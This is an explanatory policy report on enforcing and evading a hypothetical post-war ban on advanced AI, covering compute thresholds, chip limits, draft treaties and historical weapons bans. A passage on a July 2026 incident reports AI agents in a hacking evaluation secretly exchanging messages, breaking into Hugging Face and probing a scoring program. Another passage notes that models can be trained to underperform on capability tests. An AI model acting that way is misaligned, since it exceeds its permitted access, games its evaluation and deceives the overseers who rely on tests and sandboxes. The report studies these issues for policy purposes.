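# How a Ban on Advanced AI Would Be Enforced and Evaded After a War

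## What such a ban would cover and what evidence bears on it

A ban on advanced AI would make it illegal to build or run the most capable artificial intelligence systems. States could agree to it among themselves or impose it on others. The idea that a war might lead to such a ban comes from fiction. Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* (1872) describes a country that destroyed its machines after a civil war over them, and Frank Herbert's *Dune* (1965) takes place long after a crusade against "thinking machines". No actual war has ended in such a ban, and no international one exists. Researchers can still ask whether a coalition of states could enforce one, how governments, firms and armed groups would evade it, and what traces they would leave.

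"Advanced AI" here means general-purpose AI systems at or near the current frontier of capability. Public debate more often uses the word "superintelligence". Campaigners use it for a future system that would outdo people at almost every mental task, while the Trump administration uses "super intelligence", or SI, for AI in general. A ban on superintelligence in the campaigners' sense could leave every present model legal. A ban on advanced AI would cover products that companies already sell and the data centres that run them. A ban on all military AI would go further and cover small autonomous weapons, which are cheap drones or munitions that find or follow a target using a small onboard program and no frontier model.

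### Three conflicts that could lead to a ban

The most familiar case is a war between states that use AI-enabled weapons. Armies already use AI to gather intelligence and select targets, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Security Council in late November 2026 that increasingly autonomous weapons were also coming within reach of non-state armed groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *UN chief warns AI is transforming warfare, urges action on autonomous weapons*. If one side wins, it can write the ban into the peace terms and send inspectors into the loser's territory, but it would have little reason to give up its own systems. The ban might also cover the wrong technology, since restricting frontier models does nothing about cheap drones.

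After a large cyberattack run by AI, against power grids or banks for example, there may be no surrender and no occupied territory, and the victims may not be able to prove who did it. Much of the present evidence is about what AI can do. Andrea Miotti, who founded the campaign group ControlAI and wants a ban, wrote in *Persuasion* in June 2026 that the head of the US National Security Agency had confirmed that Anthropic's model Mythos broke into almost all of "our classified systems" within hours. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that attackers are already using "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Miotti and Bessent each had a policy to defend, and neither described an attack large enough to start a war.

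The remaining case is an AI system that acts outside its operators' control. In a well-documented example from July 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and press coverage of it, the attack ran from 11 to 13 July, Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI worked out only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that their main purpose was to find out how the test's scoring program worked.

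Loss of control has therefore occurred, but only at the scale of one break-in, which the developer then moved to contain. A system that its operators cannot stop, or that does enough damage to unite governments against the technology, remains hypothetical. The incident was both a cyberattack and a loss of control, so the categories overlap. The week's delay is a problem for an enforcing coalition, because if a company can fail for days to recognise its own agents' work, a government that denies responsibility may be honestly mistaken. After a disaster of this type, there would be no defeated enemy to disarm. The next one could come from any country with large data centres, so the ban would also have to bind the states that enforce it.

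### Training, chips and weights

An AI model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers that a computer adjusts during training until the model's predictions fit the data. Running the model means passing new input through weights that no longer change. Training and running a model need very different amounts of equipment, and this difference causes much of the difficulty of a ban.

The usual measure of training is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation by a computer. For a language model a common rule of thumb is:

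training FLOP ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

where tokens are the word fragments in the training text. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, has 405 billion weights, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives roughly 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Nvidia's H100, a chip designed for this work, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second on paper and perhaps 40 per cent of that in a large training run. A single H100 would therefore need some 3,000 years. Meta used up to 16,000 of them, which brings the time down to a little over two months. The largest models since then have taken more.

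Ordinary computers cannot simply replace these chips. Each chip works on part of the same model and constantly exchanges results with the others, so the job needs fast memory and very fast links between machines. This leads to large, power-hungry sites, which advocates of a ban hope will be easy to find. Miotti points out that AI data centres use as much power as small cities, and that the Federation of American Scientists mapped the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates from freely available satellite images. He adds that one company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes almost all of the most advanced chips. He concedes that his argument will weaken over time, because more efficient chips and algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that reach a given capability with less computing, shrink the site that an inspector has to find.

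Running a trained model takes far fewer chips than training one. Stored at two bytes per weight, Llama 3.1 405B fills about 810 gigabytes. An H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes, so eleven can hold the model, and two standard servers of eight chips each are enough to run it. A data centre is needed only for large-scale use, such as serving millions of users or running thousands of agents at once.

Who holds the weights therefore matters a great deal. When a company keeps them on its own servers, a government can act through the company. According to Miotti, the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Mythos and its scaled-back public version, Fable 5, and Anthropic then had to disable both. Anthropic released a successor, Fable 5.1, on 1 September, 9to5Mac reported. A government can't act this way on an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, because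 the copies are already on other people's machines. China's President Xi Jinping has been promoting open-source AI to developing countries, and proposed a shared community for it at the 2026 BRICS summit, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Each widely copied model would be one more that a later ban has to deal with.

A drone's target-recognition program needs far less computing than a frontier model because it only has to pick out a few kinds of object in a camera picture. Compact object-recognition networks, like those in civilian cameras, can have around 3 million weights and need about 10 billion operations per picture. At 30 pictures a second, that is about 0.03 per cent of an H100's theoretical peak speed, well within the range of a small, cheap processor. Training such a network takes tens of millions of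 times less computing than training Llama 3.1 405B did. A computing threshold, a legal limit on the FLOP used to train a model, could therefore cover every frontier model without covering the drone program.

Regulators also need a way to count chips of different types. The common unit is the H100-equivalent, which is the computing power of one H100, so a chip half as fast counts as half. The unit is slightly misleading because it leaves out memory. Nvidia's later H200 does arithmetic at about the same speed as an H100 and so counts as roughly one, but it has more memory (141 gigabytes) and runs large models better.

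Nearly everything discussed here is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military uses, so possession alone doesn't prove a violation. The chips that train a forbidden model can also train permitted ones. An enforcing coalition would have to check how people use the equipment, which is harder than finding it. This is verification, the work of checking whether a party obeys the rules. Enforcement is what others do to make a party obey, or to stop it when it doesn't. An agreement can be strong in one and weak in the other; for example, inspectors may prove a violation that no government is willing to punish.

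### The politics in late 2026

Calls for a prohibition began before the Hugging Face attack. MLex's *Global 'red lines' on AI essential, say industry leaders, politicians, laureates* (2025) reports that in September 2025 more than 200 public figures, including senior staff of leading AI companies, asked governments to agree on international "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026. A month later the Future of Life Institute, a US campaign group, published an open letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. According to The Jakarta Post's *AI experts, politicians urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025), the ban was to last until the technology was reliably safe and controllable and had public support. Somebody would have to judge when those conditions had been met.

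At the UN General Assembly in September 2026, governments asked for much less than a ban. On 21 September, the leaders of Finland and Norway launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", which 22 leaders endorsed. They wanted companies to test models before release and states to share reports of serious incidents. They also urged UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds. Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026) reproduces this passage, which does not mention penalties. Finland's President Alexander Stubb said he would prefer a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The signatories did not ask for a slowdown or a pause, as the Greek news site enikos.gr reported in *AI*,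 relaying Politico. The call is not binding and does not define the thresholds, and the list of signatories in Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) does not include the United States, China, Britain or France.

The demands for prohibition that week came mostly from campaigners and two members of the US Congress. Miotti (2026) urged governments to act without waiting for another warning in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026), the head of the Future of Life Institute, asked every country to halt work on the most dangerous capabilities, above all recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar presented a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. The bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled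 Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The Republicans have since suffered losses in the midterm elections.

President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI at the same Assembly. As an alternative, he and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord at the White House on 29 September. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* describes it as mainly self-regulation. The accord is voluntary, so a company that left it would not break any law.

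The United States and China have gone a little further with each other than either has with the UN. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that in September they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with a first meeting due by November. In Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, Bessent described its aims as preventing misunderstandings, sharing good practice in testing models, keeping human judgement in control and setting up a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. The Chinese state agency Xinhua gave a looser account, carried in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), in which Xi told Trump that the two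 countries should work together to keep AI under human control. Neither account mentions a way to check the promise, and on the day of the meeting Trump told a summit of Pacific leaders that his country would not allow any "globalist regulation" of the technology.

In late November, with the "red lines" deadline weeks away, Guterres was still asking UN members for a multilateral framework, now by the following year. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. None of these governments was negotiating a ban, so a forecast of how a ban would work has to draw on other evidence.

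### Three bodies of evidence

The evidence closest in subject is a small set of draft treaties in which researchers and campaigners set out how states could limit AI. The drafts are useful because writing them required choosing numbers, naming inspectors and deciding what happens to a violator. But they are untested, since no state has tried to cheat on one, and they were written for governments that join willingly, which a defeated or frightened country may not do.

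Unlike the drafts, export controls on AI chips have a record of real evasion, including smugglers, front companies and court cases. But one side imposes these controls on the other. The Chinese government never agreed to them, does not have to let inspectors into its data centres and has good reason to look for substitutes. Bessent said in November that Chinese firms were ordering few of the H200 chips they could buy with a licence, because China was trying to build its own. Under a ban that both sides had accepted, a domestic chip industry might also be inspected. The controls can therefore show how goods leak through a supply chain, but they are much weaker evidence of how a government behaves after it signs an agreement.

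Past weapons bans are the only evidence about what victors do after a war. The Allies disarmed Germany under the Treaty of Versailles of 1919, and UN inspectors dismantled Iraq's chemical and nuclear programmes after its defeat in 1991. In both cases a victorious coalition could send people in, and it met determined cheating. The comparison is weaker when it comes to the technology. Inspectors could count shells and blow up factories, but a thief can copy a model's weights onto a few drives and leave the original in place. AI also has hundreds of millions of civilian customers, which poison gas did not.

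The nuclear comparison, which advocates of a ban favour, needs particular care. Sanders has cited Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev's treaty-making, but their 1987 agreement removed missiles from two states that had not fought each other and could count each other's launchers. Miotti notes that nobody has detonated a nuclear weapon in a conflict since 1945. Fear of retaliation explains at least part of that, and the non-proliferation treaty let five states keep their arsenals.

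## How wars have led to weapons bans, and when they have not

After a war involving AI, governments would first have to decide whether to ban anything, and then whom the ban should bind. A victor can disarm the loser and keep its own weapons. Rivals that both survive can agree to mutual limits. A society can also give up a technology on its own. These arrangements differ in who has to consent, who may inspect and how long the ban is likely to last.

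Victors can demand almost any inspection rights in the peace terms, because a defeated state agrees under threat. They imposed broad inspection rights on Germany at Versailles and on Iraq in 1991, and after 1945 the Allies also controlled scientific research in occupied Germany and Japan. Such a ban can be written as permanent, but in practice it lasts only as long as the victors will pay for inspectors and threaten force, because the loser may still want the weapons.

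When both rivals survive a war, each has to want the ban. Neither can easily demand inspections that it would refuse at home, so inspection rights tend to be mutual or weak. The ban lasts as long as each side could retaliate against a violation and believes the other is complying.

A country can impose a ban on itself without foreign consent or inspectors. The standard example is Japan's turn away from firearms, which Scharre and Lamberth (2022) describe in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*. Tokugawa Ieyasu ended a long period of civil war in 1603. His government ordered all gunsmiths to move to one town in 1607, licensed their orders, and from 1609 paid them a salary whether or not they made any guns. It never outlawed firearms, but output fell to between 250 and 300 small guns every second year, in a country with half a million samurai.

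This lasted about 250 years because Japan had weak neighbours and, apart from one brief rebellion, no serious internal threat. It ended after an American naval squadron arrived in 1853 with far heavier guns. In England, by contrast, Henry VIII restricted gun ownership to the rich in 1523 but opened it to all men and boys of 16 or over in 1543, when he went to war with France. A modern state with armed rivals is closer to Henry's position than to Japan's.

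### The Geneva Protocol of 1925

When the First World War began, a declaration signed at The Hague in 1899 already prohibited projectiles that spread asphyxiating gas. France tried tear gas grenades in August 1914, and Germany fired shells filled with irritants at British troops that October and at Russian troops in January 1915, all without effect. On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German soldiers opened 5,730 canisters by hand and let the wind carry 170 tons of chlorine towards the French and British lines. The cloud killed or injured about 6,000 French troops. When Britain and France protested, Germany replied that the declaration covered only projectiles and that its troops had used canisters. Germany's enemies soon had gas too, and by the end of the war the armies had fired 66 million gas shells.

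Gas killed an estimated 90,000 people in the First World War, less than 1 per cent of the dead, and Scharre and Lamberth judge that it had little effect on the outcome. Troops with protective equipment seldom died from it. The governments that met after the war were therefore considering whether to give up a weapon that had horrified the public but had not won the war for either side.

The five main victors signed a treaty against gas in 1922, but France never ratified it. The Geneva Protocol of June 1925 repeated the prohibition and added bacteriological weapons. It prohibited only the use of these weapons in war, so states could still develop, make, store and sell them, and it provided for no inspectors or penalties. Many governments attached reservations. A common one limited the promise to other members, and Britain, France and the Soviet Union declared that the protocol would stop binding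 them if an enemy broke it. With these conditions, the protocol amounted to a promise not to use the weapons first against another member.

How well the Geneva Protocol prevented gas attacks depended heavily on whether the victim could retaliate. Italy ratified the protocol in 1928 but used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936. Japan, which had signed without ratifying, used gas against China, which had none. Britain, the United States, Germany and the Soviet Union each held tens of thousands of tons of mustard gas during the Second World War but hardly used it on the battlefield, even while bombing cities. Britain did plan to use it if Germany invaded. Scharre and Lamberth think the protocol helped by giving governments a clear line, but they give more weight to experience, since every army now knew that gas would bring retaliation in kind without deciding the battle.

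The gaps in the protocol remained for decades. Egypt used chemical weapons in Yemen in the 1960s, and Iraq used them against Iran in the 1980s. Governments did not conclude the Chemical Weapons Convention until 1993. It prohibits making and possessing the weapons, and it set up an organisation with the power to inspect. Lena Trabucco, a specialist in military law writing for the Hoover Institution, takes this as evidence that a rule becomes effective when an institution can check compliance and public disgust supports it. The United States destroyed the world's last declared stocks in 2023, but the Syrian government had used gas both before and after it joined the convention.

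### The Baruch Plan of 1946

In January 1946, five months after the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the UN General Assembly set up a commission to study the control of atomic energy. The main idea for how to control it came in March from an American committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, whose advisers included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. The committee believed that inspection alone would fail, so it proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own the uranium and run every dangerous plant (Zaidi and Dafoe, *International Control of Powerful Technology*, 2021). The authority would spread the plants across several countries so that no single state would hold them all if the scheme collapsed.

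President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to negotiate international control of atomic energy. Baruch presented a revised plan on 14 June 1946, in a speech reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946). Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage all atomic activities that could threaten world security, and license and inspect the rest. Only the authority could do research on atomic explosives. This would make cheating easier to spot, because inspectors who found anyone else running a dangerous plant would not have to establish its purpose. In return, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and share what it knew.

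Baruch's largest addition to the March report was punishment for violations. The report had deliberately left out penalties to avoid suggesting distrust of the Soviet Union, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*. Baruch listed five offences, ranging from possession of a bomb to interference with the Authority's work, and insisted that no great power could use its veto in the UN Security Council to protect a violator. He worried about how quickly a violator could build a bomb. A country starting from nothing might need several years, he said, but one that seized an Authority plant might need 12 months or less. Arms control specialists now call this the breakout time, the time a party would need to build what is banned after deciding to break the ban.

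Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that some delegates privately called the veto clause "unrealistic". The clause may also have been unnecessary. Henry Wallace, the US Secretary of Commerce, argued that if one state broke the treaty, the others would be free to respond however they liked, including by war, and a Security Council vote could not stop them. But Baruch had stressed the issue so much in public that he had little room to compromise.

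The order of steps was harder to settle. The United States would keep its bombs, and could go on making more, until the control system was working, while the Soviet Union would have to disclose its uranium supplies near the start. Wallace pointed out that the Soviet government had only its uranium and the state of its research to bargain with, and that Baruch was asking it to reveal both first. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, since Washington could have learned the Soviet secrets, then withdrawn and kept its bombs.

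Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed the opposite order. States would outlaw atomic weapons, destroy them within three months, and afterwards discuss how to check compliance. Each state would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would stay. Each country's proposed order would have left the other exposed during the transition.

The commission approved Baruch's proposals in late December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet veto in the Security Council then blocked them, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. Debate continued into 1948, but by early 1947 the plan had no chance of adoption.

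Neither government wanted an agreement enough to accept the risks. The United States was sending its soldiers home and relying on the bomb to deter the Soviet army in Europe, and many officials expected the American monopoly to last for years. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a Soviet bomb in August 1945. He approved a proposal for international inspection bodies in November 1946, but the Wilson Center cautions that his interest in the talks need not mean he wanted an agreement, since he also hoped to deny the Americans any political benefit from their monopoly. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up building his own bomb.

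Zaidi and Dafoe also point out that inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would have shown it where to bomb the Soviet Union, a problem that goodwill would not have removed. They doubt that better diplomacy could have saved the plan, and suggest that a bargain might have been easier if the two sides had been equally strong. A bargain over AI may be easier in that respect, since the United States and China would each have advanced systems to give up. It is harder in other ways because, as Zaidi and Dafoe note, private companies lead the development of AI, the technology is widely shared and it already has great economic value. In 1946 the basic science behind atomic technology was broadly known, but states controlled the technology and guarded it closely, and its economic value was still unclear.

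### Scharre and Lamberth's factors

Scharre and Lamberth explain the mixed record by separating how much states want a ban (its desirability) from whether they could make one work (its feasibility). Desirability depends on a weapon's military value weighed against its "horribleness", which covers the suffering it causes, the danger to civilians, the risk of starting a war and the threat to the existing political order. Military value usually counts for most. Nuclear weapons are more horrible than gas, but states have kept them because they are decisive. During a war, governments hold back from using a weapon mainly because they fear the enemy will use it against them in return.

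Feasibility has four parts:

- **Clarity.** "No gas" is easy to understand. Rules that allowed bombing of some targets and forbade others broke down during the world wars.
- **Ability to comply.** Before the world wars and between them, governments promised to limit submarine warfare, then found that submarines could not operate well within the limits.
- **Ability to verify.** This can mean formal inspections, but satellites or ordinary intelligence work may be enough.
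- **Number of states needed.** Two superpowers could agree on complicated missile treaties that a hundred states could not.

Scharre and Lamberth find that whether a ban is legally binding makes little difference to whether it succeeds, because states have broken binding treaties and kept informal promises. They also find that one successful ban makes a related one easier, and that any of the factors affecting a ban's success can change as the technology develops.

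They wrote in October 2022 about military uses of AI, so applying their factors to a ban on frontier models goes further than they did. Advanced AI has high military value because the same model can help with intelligence, planning and hacking, and nobody knows the upper limit of that value. Its horribleness is still mostly hypothetical. Fear of retaliation would restrain visible attacks but not secret use. On desirability, advanced AI therefore looks more like nuclear weapons than gas, and a ban would be harder still because it would take away products that civilians pay for.

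The feasibility of an AI ban is more mixed. Scharre and Lamberth compare "no AI" to a nineteenth-century promise of "no industrialization", because it would be unclear what either one prohibited. A limit on the size of training runs would be clearer, although the exact number would be somewhat arbitrary. Complying would be simple in one sense, since nobody trains a frontier model by accident. Inspectors would find software hard to check, because a state could update it after they left, but chips and data centres are easier to find. Few countries can make the chips or afford the largest training runs, so a ban could begin with a few members. The greater obstacle is that the main powers may not want such a ban. If they did, they would have a reasonable chance of making it work for a time.

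A ban on small autonomous weapons would be less feasible in almost every respect. Autonomy is a matter of degree, and a drone that steers itself for the last few hundred metres looks the same as one that a pilot steers all the way. Scharre and Lamberth suggest that states worried about swarms could prohibit all small armed drones, because outsiders can see a drone but not its software. That line would be clear, but armies would have to give up piloted drones too. Compliance would also get harder during a war, because a drone that can finish an attack alone becomes much more useful once jamming cuts its link to the pilot. An army that had promised to keep a person in control would then be under pressure to break that promise, much as navies were with submarines. A very large number of states would also have to join, and armed groups that sign no treaties would have to comply.

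### Would a disaster create the will for a ban?

Many people expect governments to act only after a catastrophe, and the years after 1945 give this view some support. Zaidi and Dafoe explain why officials took seriously a plan as radical as international ownership of atomic energy. They point to the fear that the next war would wipe out whole cities, a feeling after years of fighting that ordinary politics had failed, American influence over the post-war settlement, and scientists who organised to argue for control. A terrible AI war could recreate all of these conditions, and it could also produce a victor strong enough to impose terms without waiting for agreement.

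But horror at a weapon has often failed to lead to a ban when the weapon was useful. Popes prohibited the use of crossbows against Christians in 1097 and 1139, but the weapon was in wide use by the end of the twelfth century. Aerial bombing killed far more people than gas, and governments came to treat it as a normal part of war. Trabucco concludes in her Hoover Institution essay that attempts to ban a technology usually collapse once it becomes central to military power. She still thinks a first catastrophe might create political will, but urges governments not to wait for one.

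The war in Ukraine fits her pattern. *How AI Is Eroding the Norms of War* (2025), a commentary from the front published by AI Frontiers, attributed 70 to 80 per cent of battlefield casualties to drones. That figure covers all drones, and human operators still authorised the strikes at that time. The commander of Ukraine's drone forces described a "robots first" strategy, and Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, said that Ukraine had no rules limiting military AI because it needed whatever would work against Russian troops. Other states wanted to copy the results. NATO opened a joint training centre with Ukraine, Britain unveiled an autonomous jamming drone that drew on lessons from the war, and a German start-up developed an attack drone that finds its own targets.

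Ukraine's suffering in the war did not lead its government to support a ban on autonomous weapons. Ukraine abstained in December 2024 when the UN General Assembly voted on a resolution that proposed banning some of these weapons and regulating others. 166 states supported the resolution, and Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against it. Some Ukrainian soldiers, however, told AI Frontiers that they wanted a human involved in every decision.

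*Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* (Hiebert) cites press reports that American forces used Anthropic's frontier model Claude to assess intelligence and plan strikes in Iran, hours after the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 27 February 2026. Anthropic had refused to license its models for fully autonomous lethal weapons or mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon gave itself six months to remove Claude and signed a replacement deal with OpenAI on the day of the designation. Armed forces that keep using a model their own department has just blacklisted would find it very hard to obey a general ban in wartime.

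Demand for military AI predates the Iran campaign. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a strategy in January 2026 to remove bureaucratic barriers to it, and researchers at Georgetown University found Chinese military purchasing requests for AI going back to 2022. But countries did become less willing to accept even loose limits. More than 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed a non-binding plan for responsible military AI in Seoul in 2024. At the next summit, in Spain, only 35 of 85 did, and the United States, China, Russia and Israel refused. Hiebert blames great-power ambition more broadly, so the wars explain only part of the change.

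Both wars show what governments do when AI helps them fight, but not what they would do after AI had caused a disaster for its own users. At the Battle of Loos in 1915, the wind blew British chlorine back over British troops. Britain kept using gas but switched to shells, which carried it away from British lines. A government shaken by an AI system it could not control might likewise ask for better controls before it considered a ban.

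### Three ways an AI war could end

What follows is reasoning from the cases above, and other outcomes are possible.

A clear victor could close the loser's data centres more easily than it could control chips and models in neutral countries, or any copies of the weights that people in the losing country had sent abroad. The victors might also be a coalition of rivals. In 1946 the Allies were keeping Germany and Japan disarmed while the United States built more atomic bombs and the Soviet Union worked on its first. The winners of a future war could likewise ban the loser's AI while racing each other to develop their own. To stop that race they would need an agreement with one another, and they would face Baruch's problem of who gives up what first.

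If the war ended in a stalemate, both sides would still be armed and able to hurt each other. The easiest agreement would then resemble the Geneva Protocol. Each side would keep its systems but agree not to use certain AI attacks first, and the threat of retaliation would be the main means of enforcement. This would suit attacks with visible effects, such as an attack on a power grid, if the victim could identify the attacker. It would do little to prevent the use of models for planning or espionage, which the other side might never notice. A broader ban would have to limit possession. A freeze on new training might be easier to accept than disarmament, because neither side would have to destroy anything first, but the side that was behind would have reason to refuse, since a freeze would keep it behind. If both accepted, the freeze would probably last only while each could check the other's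 compliance and thought the balance tolerable.

After an untraceable cyberattack or a loss of control over an AI system, countries might not agree on who was to blame, and there might be no defeated state to force to admit inspectors. Individual countries could quickly ban the systems they blamed, but a government that feared its rivals were secretly continuing would be tempted to resume work. An international ban would need the consent of every country able to build the systems, including countries that suspected one another of causing the disaster. It would also have to give inspectors extensive access, since any of these countries might have the next accident.

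The danger that advanced AI poses to its own operators could make a ban easier to agree on. A system that harms the side using it is worth less as a weapon, so a government that believed in this danger would give up less by joining the ban. The government would first have to accept an account of what went wrong, so a treaty might have to wait for a joint investigation. If the investigators blamed one company's mistake, other governments could decide that their own systems were safe enough to keep.

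## Setting the limit: what is prohibited and how long a computing threshold holds

A coalition that agreed to ban advanced AI would still need a definition that inspectors could apply. The ban could limit the size of training runs, the abilities of models, the ownership of chips, the uses of AI, or AI research. Most proposals combine several of these limits because each one misses some dangerous activity and catches some harmless activity.

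### Five things a ban could target

The size of a training run is the easiest criterion to express as a number. A developer has to plan it in advance, so the coalition can refuse permission before the model exists. Inspectors could compare the declared run with the chips at the site, their operating records and the electricity they used. But a size limit also catches large scientific models. ESM3, a protein model that EvolutionaryScale released in 2024, took slightly more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train, close to what some capable chatbots needed. The limit also misses any dangerous model trained with less computing than it allows.

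A limit on capability targets the danger more directly. Inspectors would test a model, for instance on finding flaws in software, and forbid it if it did too well. This would ban useful products, since the skill that helps an attacker find a flaw also helps a company repair it. Tests can underestimate a model, because a developer can train it to do badly on them and users can later get more out of it by giving it better tools. The larger problem for a ban is that inspectors can test a model only after someone has built it, and by then a thief can copy the weights.

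Chips are physical objects, so inspectors can count them. A US Senate bill from the previous Congress took this approach, defining a "covered data center" by a capacity of 10²⁰ operations, according to its text on GovInfo. If this means operations per second, as in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, the threshold equals the theoretical peak of about 100,000 H100s. A much lower limit would cover universities and companies that only run permitted models. Counting chips also does not solve the dual-use problem.

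Rules about how AI is used would disrupt ordinary customers least. A treaty could forbid AI attacks on power grids without restricting any model or chip. But inspectors would have little to inspect until someone broke the rule, and a state could keep everything it needed to break it, as states kept their poison gas under the Geneva Protocol.

A ban on research would try to stop the discoveries that make the other limits obsolete. Inspectors could interview researchers, read what they publish and check the code behind permitted training runs. They would inevitably interfere with ordinary computer science, including work that makes AI cheaper and helps it use less electricity. They would also miss discoveries that a few people made in private.

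### The limits in the MIRI draft

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is one of the most detailed draft treaties. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe, and it proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Developers could train models freely up to 10²² FLOP, would need approval and monitoring between 10²² and 10²⁴, and could not train above 10²⁴. Nobody could keep chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s together outside a monitored site.

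MIRI's *Summary* adds a stricter limit of 10²³ FLOP for post-training, the further training that turns a basic model into a better assistant or reasoner. Without this limit, a developer could greatly improve an existing large open-weight model with fairly little computing.

To get approval, a developer would give its code, its data and an estimate of the training FLOP to a new inspectorate, the Coalition Technical Body. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to agree. The Body could ask for data on the model at set points in the training run and pause the run if the results alarmed it. It could also authorise specialised training, such as for medicine, which might allow a model like ESM3 that the limit would otherwise prohibit.

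Scher and colleagues set their limits low because nobody knows how much training compute makes a model dangerous. Llama 3.1 405B used 38 times their upper limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. Two open-weight models trained with less compute also exceed it. DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, used about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B used about 5 × 10²⁴. At a common ratio of 20 training tokens per weight, 10²⁴ FLOP is enough to train a model with about 90 billion weights.

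The draft lets people keep using existing models, which makes sense only if none of them is dangerous enough to ban. Scher and colleagues accept that if a model that could cause a catastrophe when run already existed, governments would have to control running models as well as training them, by more invasive means. A coalition that had just fought an AI war would probably face this problem from the first day, because the models that did the damage would still exist.

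The limit on chips can be checked against the limits on training by calculating how long an unmonitored cluster of legal size would take to reach them. Sixteen H100s, each doing about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, together do 6.4 × 10¹⁵ a second. Dividing a training limit by that rate gives the time in seconds.

| Training limit (FLOP) | What happens there under the MIRI draft | Time on 16 H100s |
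|---|---|---|
| 10²² | Monitoring and approval begin | 18 days |
| 10²³ | Ban on post-training begins | 6 months |
| 10²⁴ | Ban on all training begins | 5 years |

The chip limit therefore protects the 10²⁴ threshold fairly well and the lower ones hardly at all. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares such a cluster to that of a well-funded university laboratory. Its owner could exceed the monitoring threshold in under three weeks, and inspectors would learn of it only if the owner reported the run or someone else revealed it. The times in the table may also be too long. An H100 works about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, which DeepSeek has used for much of its training, so a run listed as taking five years could take two and a half.

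Andrea Miotti, the campaigner for a ban, and Akash Wasil, a policy researcher, had proposed a simpler treaty in 2023. Its main provision was a global compute cap, a limit on the number of operations anyone could use to develop an AI system, which an international agency would enforce. A cap alone would be easier to negotiate than MIRI's package, but it would not let inspectors monitor runs just below the limit, which a developer planning to break the treaty could use for practice.

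### The Sanders bill

The American bill of September 2026 limits both training compute and capability. Sanders introduced it in the Senate as S. 5493, and Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, a day later, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Besides banning superintelligence, the bill would temporarily pause work on "advanced" AI, defined as systems whose training took at least 10²⁵ integer or floating-point operations. Because integer operations count, a developer could not avoid the pause by doing the arithmetic in whole numbers and claiming to have used no floating-point operations. A new Secretary of Artificial Intelligence would adjust the threshold every year.

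During the pause, companies could not train, modify or fine-tune advanced systems, or deploy any they had not yet released. They could still work on a system to remove a dangerous ability or to disable it, according to Teknófilo's *La carrera de la IA podría tener un nuevo freno*. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued its rules, so a president could prolong it by leaving posts empty. After that, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department, as Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*.

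The bill's threshold of 10²⁵ is ten times MIRI's upper limit. MIRI estimates that about 30 models were above 10²⁵ as of 2025, starting with GPT-4. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B are below it, so American companies could keep training models of that size during the pause. Another Senate bill, S. 2938, would start at 10²⁶, according to the legislation site Congress Docket, so it would not cover Llama 3.1 405B either.

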